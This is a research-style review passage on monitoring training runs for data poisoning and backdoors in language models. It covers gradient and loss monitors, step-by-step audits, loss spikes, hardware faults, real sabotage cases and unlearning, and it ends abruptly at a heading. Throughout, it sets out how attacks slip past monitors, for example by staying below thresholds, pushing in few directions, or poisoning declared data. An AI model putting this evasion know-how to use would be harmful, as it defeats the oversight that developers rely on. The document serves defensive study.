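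Published attacks can succeed in far fewer than 2,500 steps. Blagoev and colleagues fed malicious answers into shared reinforcement learning, and their attacks succeeded in as few as 50 iterations. The bias would have to be at least $0.71s$ to trigger an alarm by step 50. Such a fast attack may well have a bias that large, but the comparison is only rough because the experiment exchanged text instead of gradients.

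A monitor that restarts its totals every $W$ steps will also miss any bias smaller than $zs/\sqrt{W}$, however long the run lasts. The attack with gradients scaled by 0.6 escaped Safeguard SGD for the whole run by staying below a known threshold, and it reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

The 2,500 steps also assume that the monitor measures along the attacker's direction, which it wouldn't know. Safeguard SGD measures the distance across all the weights, so the noise in every weight counts. Suppose there are $D$ weights with independent noise of equal size. The squared distance then varies by chance by about $s^2 T\sqrt{2D}$, while the bias adds $d^2T^2$, so the alarm needs

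$$T > z\sqrt{2D}\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

For a million weights and the same bias of $0.1s$ in a single direction, that is about 700,000 steps. Real gradient noise is not independent across weights, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, it suggests that Safeguard SGD caught the shift of 0.3 standard deviations so easily because that attack moves every weight at once. A backdoor attacker who pushes in only a few directions would probably be much harder to catch.

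### Tests on shared training of language models

The largest tests on language models were of SENTINEL, a monitor that Dolatabadi and colleagues built for pipelines. In the main tests, 128 workers trained a model with 600 million parameters for 5,000 steps, and a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. Trusted verifier nodes between the stages compared each signal with the stage's running average, using four measures of distance. They set their thresholds from recent variation in honest signals and banned a worker after five violations, or immediately if a signal was extremely far off.

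The table shows some of the results. Without any attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| Attack | Attackers caught | Average steps to a ban | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers as activations | 100% | 6.5 | 3.83 | 7.78 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Gradient noise made to look normal | 79% | 230 | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Signs reversed in 10% of gradient values | 0% | – | 3.98 | 3.99 |

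Most of the crude attacks lasted six or seven steps, about what the five-violation rule allows. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little damage, and prove that undetected workers can shift the final result only by an amount proportional to the threshold. Still, a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.98 means about 18% higher perplexity, which many developers would not accept.

Memory was essential here too. When the verifiers compared each signal with the current average across workers instead of a running one, only 23% of the workers they flagged were malicious, and the final loss was 6.25. But SENTINEL only tracks what is normal for a stage, not how each worker has deviated over time. Apart from counting violations, it evaluates each signal on its own. A worker that stays just below the threshold at every step never builds up a record, so the drift calculation doesn't apply,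 and the monitor might never raise an alarm.

In a larger test, 176 workers trained a model with 4 billion parameters. SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was about 0.05 higher than in a run without attacks. The researchers also ran the system on 128 machines around the world, but they simulated the attackers in all of these tests. They assumed that the first and last stages were honest, and that every worker behaved well for the first 1,000 steps while the verifiers learned what was normal.

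None of these attacks planted a backdoor. The gradual attack from a single middle stage in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* would be a harder test. Its backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after the finished model went through safety training.

Biswas and colleagues tested a monitor called CHORUS against backdoors. It examines how a received adapter behaves instead of comparing its weights. The receiving node writes a prompt with three worked examples, two of them ordinary. In the other, the request contains an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", and the answer is a refusal. The prompt ends with a new request containing the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more readily than a clean one, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. If the adapter refuses on more than 25% of such prompts, the node votes to reject it. The nodes that received the same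 adapter decide by majority vote.

A parallel test replaces the refusal with a helpful answer. If the adapter refuses anyway, the node records the wording and checks whether showing it in a prompt makes the adapter more likely to repeat it. This greatly increases the likelihood for a clean adapter but has little effect on one that has memorised the sentence, presumably because the sentence was already likely.

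Each test alone missed 8–10% of the attacker's adapters in the main setting, but together they caught all of them in every round. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters and kept average attack success among the attacker's neighbours at or below 2.2%. AlignIns, a detector that looks for adapters whose weights point in an unusual direction, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the malicious ones.

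CHORUS can reject an adapter in the first round, and undefended nodes showed almost no sign of the backdoor for twelve rounds, so its lead time is about twelve rounds. Few monitors have shown a lead time that is so clearly positive. But it comes partly from knowing what to look for. The probes demonstrate refusals, and detecting a different backdoor, such as one that inserted insecure code, would require different probes. The vote also requires an honest majority among each node's neighbours.

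When machines share written answers, a machine can check each answer before training on it, so the answers it rejects never reach the model. Blagoev and colleagues tried two such checks on mathematics and coding tasks. One measures how probable the answer's tokens are, and the other uses a language model to judge the answer. These checks stopped every attack except one that makes the model write correct but needlessly long answers.

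### Audits that repeat the training

These monitors all depend on a majority of honest machines or on trusted verifiers. If one person or company runs the whole training process and may be lying about it, there are no honest copies to compare with. An auditor can instead repeat part of the training and check that the result matches.

Seddik and colleagues describe proof-of-learning, a 2021 method in which the trainer hands over the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and the auditor retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next. A complete check therefore takes as much computation as the original run, and it normally happens after the run, too late to intervene. Seddik and colleagues add that the method is ineffective against small changes to the weights, such as those that plant a backdoor. This is probably because rounding differences between computers build up over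 long stretches between checkpoints, so the auditor has to tolerate some mismatch, and the changes that plant a backdoor can be small enough to fall within that tolerance.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proofs of training data in 2023. Their method checks weight updates and losses for signs of undeclared data, and uses the model's memorization of individual examples to check whether the trainer left out any of the declared data. According to Seddik and colleagues, it doesn't detect backdoors.

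Proof-of-Training-Steps, which Seddik and colleagues published in October 2025, checks one step at a time while training is still going on. The protocol has four stages:

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights, $W_t$.
2. The trainer takes one step and sends the auditor the new weights, together with the recipe: the batch, the optimiser, the loss function, the random seeds and, where relevant, the software and hardware.
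3. The auditor freezes the early layers and repeats the step for the last layer or last few layers only.
4. The auditor compares its own version of those layers with the trainer's, and accepts the step if

$$\left\lVert W^{(r)}_{t+1,\text{auditor}} - W^{(r)}_{t+1,\text{trainer}} \right\rVert_2 < \varepsilon$$

where $W^{(r)}$ stands for the weights of the layers that the auditor repeated.

The comparison still works when the early layers are frozen, because both parties compute the gradient at the same starting weights. In an honest step, the last layers should therefore match except for rounding.

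The auditor repeats honest training several times with some randomness, measures the distances between the results, and sets the threshold $\varepsilon$ at a quantile of those distances. Seddik and colleagues do not report a false positive rate. A threshold at the 99th percentile would wrongly flag about 1% of honest steps, or 100 steps in a run of 10,000, so the auditor would need a stricter threshold or a second check for flagged steps.

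They tested the protocol on fine-tuning runs of four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The dishonest trainer declared a clean batch but trained on one with at least 10% poisoned examples. Some of the poison taught the model to refuse harmless requests when a trigger was present, and some taught it to comply with harmful ones. The refusal backdoor was already fairly effective at 10% poison, with average success rates between 16% and 56% depending on the model, although results varied a lot between runs. The compliance backdoor usually needed a much higher percentage of poisoned examples.

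Repeating only the output layer was enough to detect the deception at 10% poison in three of the four models. In Llama-3.2-1B, it detected the deception only at 50%, although the refusal backdoor at 10% worked better on that model than on the others. Repeating a few more layers made the check considerably more sensitive. In Falcon3-1B, the extra layers held only 3.7% of the weights.

The trainer might also secretly take extra steps before reporting. Seddik and colleagues tried up to three hidden poisoned steps on the smallest model, and these were easier to detect than a single poisoned step. Three hidden steps more than tripled the distance between the two sets of weights.

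The check was up to three times as fast as a training step, with the best result on Falcon3-1B. A much larger saving is unlikely with this design because the auditor must run the whole batch through the entire model to reach the last layers, which takes about a third of the computation of a normal step. Auditing every step would therefore add at least a third to the compute of the run. Checking several steps at once doesn't help, because the trainer keeps updating layers that the auditor holds frozen, so the mismatch grows even when the trainer is honest.

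Random checks would take less compute. Suppose a backdoor takes 20 poisoned steps and the auditor checks a random tenth of all steps. The auditor then has an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of checking at least one poisoned step, using about 3% extra compute. This works only if the trainer has to commit to the weights of every step before learning which steps the auditor will check.

An auditor who checks every step as it happens raises the alarm at the first poisoned step, far earlier than any monitor of losses or gradients. Even the densest poison that Souly and colleagues tried on language models took about four batches to work, so the alarm would normally come before the poison took effect, and undoing the damage would mean discarding only one step.

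However, the auditor compares only the last layers, so a trainer could compute the update to those layers honestly from the declared batch and take the update to the earlier layers from a poisoned one. The next check would start from the altered weights and also pass. The reported experiments don't include such an attack. An auditor could detect it by occasionally repeating a full training step, which would take as much compute as the original step.

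The method requires the trainer and the auditor to use identical hardware, because different processors round differently. It does not suit LoRA well, a popular way of fine-tuning through small adapters, which does not normally adjust the layers that the auditor checks. Seddik and colleagues have not yet tested larger models, pretraining or reinforcement learning. They also did not test poison rates below 10%, whereas one poisoned document of the kind Souly and colleagues used would make up about 0.04% of a batch of 4 million tokens. An exact repetition should in principle reveal even that, but only if the difference is larger than the rounding error.

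A more basic limit is that the audit detects only departures from the declared recipe, so it misses poison in the declared data. If the declared batch contains poisoned documents, the auditor repeats the step on the same documents, gets the same corrupted weights and accepts them. A developer who unknowingly scraped 250 poisoned documents from the web could pass an audit of every step and still end up with a backdoored model.

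## Records of real training runs: spikes, faults and sabotage

Alarms are routine in large training runs. The most familiar is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the average loss, which developers usually attribute to unstable optimisation or faulty hardware rather than to an attacker.

PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022, had roughly 20 spikes during training. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, reports that the PaLM team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped the batch that triggered it. The logs of OPT-175B, a Meta model from the same year, record similar instabilities, and its engineers responded by lowering the learning rate and restarting. Both remedies can work without anyone finding out what caused the spike.

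### Current practice

Developers now often leave short spikes alone. The team behind *K2-V2* (2025), an open language model, rolled back only for wide spikes, those in which the loss stayed high. Its successor, *K2-Horizon* (2026), has an unusually complete public record, covering six models with up to 375 billion parameters and including stretches of training that the developers later threw away. Both projects measure how abnormal the loss is at step $t$ by

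$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

where $y_t$ is the loss, $m_t$ is the median loss over a preceding window (1% of the run) and $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance from that median. The constant puts the result on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5.

The table shows the number of spikes in pretraining. The developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a rollback here means going back to a checkpoint before the latest one.

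| Model | Steps | Spikes in the training that was kept | Spikes in discarded training | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

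The total is 1,316 spikes, counting repeats when the same steps ran again. In the first phase of the largest run, 69% of the spikes happened in training that the developers discarded, so a loss curve showing only the path to the final model would omit them.

On that run, an automatic monitor checked the last 35 minutes of losses every half hour. It restarted training from a checkpoint if ten consecutive losses exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. If the losses met only a looser test, it notified the engineers without restarting. The run was rolled back 40 times, by at most 4,217 steps, a little under 1% of its pretraining.

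The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, gave almost no advance warning of spikes. It predicted them only in the ten steps before they began, and *K2-Horizon* suggests that the rise in the norm during those steps may already be part of the spike.

These figures allow a rough calculation of how much poison such monitors would miss. One brief spike took the loss from 0.89 to 1.07, about 15 times the usual fluctuation, which must therefore have been about 0.012 nats. Each batch held 33.6 million tokens. One of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used would raise the average by about 0.0002 nats, a fiftieth of the usual fluctuation. If all 250 of the documents their attack needed landed in one batch, the rise would be about 0.056 nats, giving a $z_t$ of about 4.7, still short of a spike. (The rise would be larger, and might cross the line, if the model had not yet learned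 the backdoor.)

The attacker would need far more of these documents to trigger the automatic restart. Starting from an average loss of 0.88, the attacker would need about 400 in each of ten consecutive batches, and about 1,400 in one of those batches.

A developer who watches only the loss can miss sharp changes in a model's abilities. During later training of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint, with no corresponding spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint, and nothing suggests sabotage.

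### Whether the batch is to blame

A loss spike that recurs at the same step every time appears to be caused by bad data. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The developers resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within four steps of it.

They went back to step 196,000, and this time training passed the same point without a spike. If the replay used the same batches in the same order, the data alone can't explain the failure, and the weights and the optimiser's stored values must have mattered too.

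A loss spike can arise without any unusual data. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. A gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 1.9, the multiplier is −0.9, so $w$ changes sign at each step but gets closer to the minimum at zero, whereas if $\eta\lambda$ is 2.1, the multiplier is −1.1, so $w$ moves further from zero at each step and the loss rises.

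Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the square root of

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient for that weight and $\beta_2$ is often 0.999. If the gradients become very small for a while, $v_t$ shrinks by about 0.1% per step, and the effective learning rate grows. A direction that starts with $\eta\lambda$ at 1.5 passes 2 after about 575 such steps. The loss then begins to climb, and because $v_t$ has such a long memory, it takes time to grow enough to shorten the steps again.

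*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this pattern in a small language model whose loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, $v_t$ had been decaying at almost exactly the rate set by $\beta_2$, and each spike coincided with a sustained period above the stability limit. Lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes less frequent, including in a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. In *COPUS*, spikes also appeared when the batch size and learning rate were deliberately raised together while Adam's running average still reflected the old gradients.

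Skipping suspicious data may only postpone loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes an experiment that skipped every batch whose loss was more than 7 standard deviations from the recent average and restored the optimiser's earlier state. The spikes returned later. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), a chemistry model's loss jumped and never recovered by itself. This happened under several random orderings of the dataset, so one unlucky sequence of batches was not the cause.

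Data can still contribute to spikes. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes a model trained on a mixture of ordinary text, biological sequences and molecular structures. Its developers think occasional batches with large gradients probably triggered the spikes in its training. They compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found no meaningful damage. This is a sensible check for ordinary instability, but it would not reveal a backdoor, because held-out data normally contain no trigger.

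### Silent hardware errors

Processors sometimes calculate wrongly without crashing or reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, where "data" means the numbers inside the calculation; the training examples may be clean. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two developers' accounts of how often it happens, which cover only the errors that someone noticed. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3.

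Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. They trained the same model on a faulty and a healthy machine side by side, using software that made every calculation repeatable, so any difference between the two runs came from the hardware.

When Ma and colleagues corrected the weights after every step, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size, even on the worst machine. They also let the errors accumulate during pretraining. The loss curves stayed nearly identical to the healthy run's, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy run's weights. On one machine, the weights matched exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors only start the drift, and that the shape of the loss landscape then makes the two models diverge.

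So two models with very different weights can have the same loss curve, and you can infer little from a normal curve about what happened inside the run. Drift in the weights would also be poor evidence of tampering. After fine-tuning on a reading comprehension task, a model from one faulty machine disagreed with the healthy model on 5.2% of test questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine produced more disagreement, 6.7%.

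Some errors did visible harm. Several fine-tuning runs had loss spikes partway through but recovered. Another run spiked near the end, and the model's accuracy on that task was zero, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that the errors causing the largest immediate disturbance are not necessarily the most harmful, since some errors fade while others bias later updates.

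In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) created faults on purpose to study their traces more closely. They flipped single bits during the matrix multiplications of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, far more often than real hardware fails. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, measurably affected the loss. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

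The traces depended on where the fault occurred. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but faults in the backward pass, which calculates gradients, could push it to between 100 and $10^{19}$. Faults in one forward-pass calculation produced enormous attention scores, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others. Other forward-pass faults caused only small loss spikes, which Altenbernd and colleagues could not distinguish from normal training.

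### Telling faults from poison

Backdoor poison should look quite different from these extreme faults. A poisoned document produces a correct gradient for its text, usually of ordinary size. The poison takes effect because the gradients from many such documents push the model in a consistent direction, which hardware errors need not do. Small errors and small spikes are the hard cases, because it is difficult to infer their cause from their size.

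Repeating the calculation is more informative. Altenbernd and colleagues recompute the latest step whenever their detector finds a suspicious update, which is usually enough to remove the effect of an intermittent fault. Ma and colleagues suggest keeping a spare copy of the model that repeats a different machine's work at each step and compares the gradients. They also tried adding checksums to matrix multiplications, but these did not detect errors reliably.

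The table lists the results a developer should expect from two simple tests. These are inferred from how each cause works, not from published results.

| Cause of the alarm | Same batch and weights, healthy machine | Same batch, weights from another point in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware error | Alarm disappears | No alarm |
| False update from a dishonest machine | Alarm disappears | No alarm |
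| Unstable optimisation | Alarm returns | Often no alarm |
| Unusual or poisoned documents | Alarm returns | The same documents often stand out again |

The second test would not distinguish poison from harmless oddities such as encoded files. It also depends on timing, because a document that stood out before the model learned it may look ordinary afterwards. Repeating a training step can let a developer correct a hardware error before the next update, but it does not reveal poisoned data, which also pass a step-by-step audit.

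### The ByteDance intern

The best-known public case of sabotaged training involved an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. On 19 October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern in August. Its statement, in a translation quoted by Futurism, said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. The intern belonged to the commercial technology team, which, according to the South China Morning Post, develops advertising technology. ByteDance reported the matter to the intern's university and to industry associations.

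Much more dramatic versions were already circulating. *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* describes posts on Chinese social media claiming that the intern, unhappy with how the team allocated its resources, had disrupted a run on more than 8,000 H100 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. An anonymous audio recording that surfaced on 18 October drew more attention to the story.

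ByteDance said the claims about 8,000 processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated (TechNode, 2024), but it didn't publish its own figure, according to Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. Rogelberg's (2024) *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* puts the damage at $10 million in its headline, but the article says only that the intern "may have caused some real damage".

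The accounts also differ on what the intern affected and how. Yicai Global writes that the incident had no impact on the project. The longer quotation in Futurism says only that the company's formal commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected, which leaves open how badly the research project was harmed. Yicai Global also presents the use of malicious code as confirmed, but lists as a rumour the more specific claim that the intern used malware involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

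The quoted parts of the statement leave out the facts most useful for monitoring: how long the interference disrupted training, and whether ByteDance discovered it from a loss curve, a code review or a colleague's suspicion. The case confirms that insiders do sabotage training, but it provides no measurement of lead time. These accounts also give no sign that the intern planted a backdoor. Crude disruption is easier to notice than a backdoor, so the case may be a poor guide to what a careful insider could do.

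### Campaigns, demonstrations and missing reports

In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, a public campaign against AI developers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the campaign asks website owners to hide links to an almost endless supply of poisoned text, so that programs collecting training data will pick it up. A participant told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the text is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the group's members work for major US AI companies.

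This campaign tries to make models worse in general, with no trigger. Its effect is unknown. Developers may be able to filter the material out, since the campaign is openly advertised, but a loss monitor would probably help little because faulty code is already common in training data. The *K2-Horizon* developers, for instance, deliberately did not run the code or compare mathematical solutions with correct answers for most of their synthetic pretraining data, and they regard the mistakes as ordinary noise.

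Two Microsoft publications from November 2026 concern backdoors, but neither is evidence of a real attack on a training run. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints "can trigger" remote code execution (running an attacker's commands on someone else's computer). That wording describes what such files can do, not something that happened.

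The other is a demonstration, reported in Pogorelec (2026), *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The technique, named Lazarus, makes small changes to a model so that an agent executes the attacker's command when a trigger appears. It requires no retraining, so altering a finished model this way produces no losses or gradients for a training-run monitor to check. Comparing the delivered file with a trusted copy would be a better defence.

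No public account describes anyone catching one of these cases from a training curve. That doesn't establish how often monitors fail, because the public record is incomplete. A developer who never notices a backdoor has nothing to report, and one who does may prefer to keep quiet. Banerjee points out that poisoned examples can compromise a model's outputs while leaving "no obvious fingerprints in the final model". Successful poisoning may therefore be the kind least likely to become public. Monitoring successes could also be missing from the record, such as a batch of poisoned text that an engineer removed without recognising it as an attack.

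### What a flag is worth

Even an excellent monitor would produce mostly false alarms if poison is rare. Take a dataset of one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, the number that was enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Assume that the monitor finds every one and has a false positive rate of 0.17%, which Telltale achieved against a simple image backdoor. It then flags about 1.7 million clean documents, and the share of correct flags is

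$$\frac{250}{250 + 0.0017 \times 999{,}999{,}750} \approx \frac{1}{6{,}800}$$

If a person spent one minute on each flagged document, reading them all would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work.

| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.17% | 1.7 million | 1 in 6,800 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 in 401 |
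| 0.000025% | 250 | 1 in 2 |

For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only one in every 4 million clean documents. None of the experiments on small image and text datasets could measure a rate that low, because at that rate 50,000 clean examples would most likely produce no false flags.

A second monitor would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same false positive rate, it would wrongly flag only about 2,900 of the 1.7 million clean documents that the first had flagged, and about one in 13 of the documents that both flagged would be poisoned. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since both monitors would probably flag an encoded file or a badly garbled page.

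Flags can also be useful as a group even when almost all of them are wrong. In this example, poison makes up one in 4 million documents in the full dataset but one in 6,800 of the flagged ones, nearly 600 times the concentration. If all the poisoned documents contain the same rare string, a developer could search for strings that are common among flagged documents and almost absent elsewhere. The search would also turn up harmless boilerplate, but the list of candidates might be short enough for people to check. The search would fail if the trigger were a topic or a writing style.

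The same arithmetic applies to whole runs, where the base rate is unknown. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of poisoned runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. If one run in 100 is poisoned, 48% of its alarms are correct, but that share falls below 1% if only one run in 10,000 is poisoned.

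## After the alarm: removing data, rolling back and unlearning

An alarm raised after the model has acquired a backdoor can still be useful if the developer can repair the damage with little effort. The developer can discard the suspect data and train again, make the model unlearn that data, continue training on clean data, or return to an earlier checkpoint. The effort required depends on how precisely the monitor located the poisoned data and on what the developer saved during the run.

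### Discarding data and training again

BaDLoss, the trajectory method of Alex and colleagues, discarded 40% of the images in CIFAR-10 tests with one attack at a time. Retraining on the rest cut average attack success from 79% to 4%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from about 92% to about 85%, so the new model made nearly twice as many mistakes on them.

The accuracy loss comes mostly from discarding clean images. If 1% of the images are poisoned, at least 19,500 of the 20,000 that BaDLoss discards are clean. A less precise filter can reduce accuracy far more. Alex and colleagues also tested one that looks for unusual frequencies in images, and it removed so much of CIFAR-10 that the retrained model did no better than random guessing.

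The trial lasts 30 of the planned 100 epochs. If the final run keeps all 100 epochs but uses only 60% of the images, the two runs together take about 90% of the compute of training once, plus a little more for recording the losses. The total is this low only if the developer planned a trial from the start. If the alarm comes at the end of a full-length run, retraining on 60% of the images brings the total to about 1.6 times the compute of one run.

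### Raising the loss on suspect examples

Anti-Backdoor Learning keeps the model and uses the suspect examples to repair it. Li and colleagues divide the dataset into the isolated examples $S$ and the remaining examples $R$, then minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \ell_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss of example $i$. The minus sign reverses ordinary training for the isolated examples. Each step makes the attacker's label less likely on images that carry the trigger. Because all the poisoned images share the same link between trigger and label, breaking it on a few of them can break it for the rest.

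Because the formula averages the isolated images and those in $R$ separately, a small isolated sample can outweigh a much larger amount of poison. Suppose half of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images) is poisoned and the method isolates 500 of the poisoned images. The other 24,500 stay in $R$ and continue to train the model to learn the backdoor. The isolated images have a total weight of 1, while the poisoned images left in $R$ have a total weight of 24,500/49,500, or about 0.49. If the model treats all the poisoned images alike, the push against the backdoor is about twice as strong as the push towards it.

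Li and colleagues tested this at very high poisoning rates, isolating 1% of the data. Without the defence, all four attacks succeeded 100% of the time when half the data was poisoned.

| Attack | Attack success after unlearning, 50% poison | Attack success after unlearning, 70% poison | Clean accuracy at 50% poison, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.0% | 5.0% | 75.3%, 70.5% |
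| Trojan | 16.1% | 29.3% | 70.4%, 68.6% |
| Blend | 27.3% | 62.3% | 69.5%, 64.2% |
| Dynamic | 25.7% | 69.4% | 66.2%, 61.3% |

At a 70% poisoning rate, the weight of the poisoned images left in $R$ rises to about 0.70, which may be why the defence fails against the Blend and Dynamic attacks.

Unlearning can also damage the model. In ordinary training, an example's effect on the model weakens as the model learns it. Unlearning raises the loss instead, so the effect grows as the model gives the label less probability, and the loss has no upper limit. If the isolated group contains clean images, the model unlearns those too. Li and colleagues found that isolating more images lowered attack success further but also reduced clean accuracy. This may partly explain why Alex and colleagues found the unlearning stage unstable.

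A separate test compared ways of using the isolated images. It used the BadNets attack at a poisoning rate of 10%. The method isolated 20% of the data because most of the alternatives fail when only 1% is isolated.

| Response | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.4% |
| Drop the isolated images and fine-tune all layers | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Shuffle the labels of the isolated images | 30.2% | 83.8% |
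| Drop them and fine-tune only the last layers | 22.3% | 77.7% |
| Drop them and retrain from scratch | 11.2% | 86.0% |
| Unlearn them | 3.0% | 86.1% |

The unlearning figures in the last row are identical to the paper's main result, which used 1% isolation, so they may not be directly comparable with the other rows. The second row shows that removing the poison from the dataset does little to fix a model that has already learned it. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them barely changes the network's response to it.

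Retraining on 20% less data did not reduce accuracy here. A likely reason is that this method isolates the images with the lowest loss, which are either poisoned or easy. BaDLoss discards images with unusual loss trajectories, and many of those are probably difficult clean images that the network needs.

Li and colleagues switched from isolation to unlearning after 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs. Later switches worked slightly less well, but all four reduced attack success. An alarm dozens of epochs after the model acquires the backdoor can therefore be early enough if unlearning works. However, Qi and colleagues found that the complete defence failed against some attacks.

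### Unlearning in summarisation models

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) applied the same idea to language models fine-tuned to summarise documents. The attacks had no trigger. The poisoned examples taught the models to reverse the sentiment of a document, insert toxic language, change a fact or portray social groups unfairly.

The defence first fine-tunes a model on the suspect dataset. It then estimates how strongly each training example influenced the model and searches the most influential 20% for signs of the four attacks. That 20% contained between 87% and 89% of the poisoned examples, so unlearning again has to rely on an incomplete set of them.

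Next, the defence raises the model's loss on the flagged examples for at most 50 steps. Every 10 steps, it scores the model's summaries of 500 clean documents using ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. If the score falls below 95% of its original value, the defence restores the previous checkpoint. With about 1,000 flagged examples, this took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

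On average, the repair removed the bad behaviour in 85.3% of cases, using between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. When the attacker designed the poison to evade the defence, for example by giving each example only moderate influence, the repair worked in 78–82% of cases. ROUGE scores fell by less than 0.6%, which is evidence that the models could still summarise. Because the attacks were designed to leave ROUGE unchanged, the scores are not evidence that the poison was gone.

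Thota and Nilizadeh therefore also measured how much the models copied sentences instead of rephrasing them. Poisoning had made the models copy more, and unlearning restored 94–96% of the original behaviour. A developer can run this check because these attacks affect ordinary documents. After unlearning a backdoor, a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no equally direct way to tell whether the repair worked.

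### Continuing on clean data

The simplest response is to remove the suspect data and continue training, in the hope that the model forgets the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this with Pythia-6.9B and the trigger that switched its output to German. Once the attack worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success declined slowly, and the rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so the early decline did not reliably predict how long a backdoor would last.

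Another run included five batches of poison near the end of pretraining and then completed the original schedule with clean data. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. To take an invented example, if it fell by 10 percentage points in the first 10 steps, it would take 100 steps in total to fall by 20 points and 1,000 to fall by 30.

Clean fine-tuning eventually removed a different backdoor. Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fine-tuning data, and the attack success rate was near zero after the model had trained on 100,000 harmless examples.

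Training on examples that directly oppose the bad behaviour works much faster. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions answered in English reduced attack success almost to zero. By comparison, 1,700 steps of clean pretraining contain about 1.7 million text sequences. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 opposing examples brought attack success below 30%. None of them contained the trigger, but the researchers knew what the backdoor did. A developer who had only an unusual loss curve would not know what to train against, though reading the flagged documents might reveal it.

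Ordinary later training offers less protection. The file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, though how well it survived depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poison. In the largest model, the final success rate was 92.7% (counting any success in 32 attempts) when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, but only 3.2% when they demonstrated it in example conversations.

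Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a false rule as fact, which clean conversations never contradict, whereas the demonstrations teach a pattern of response that new conversations can overwrite. If this is right, adding more clean data of the usual kind would not help much, and the developer would need examples that contradict the rule.

### What a rollback needs

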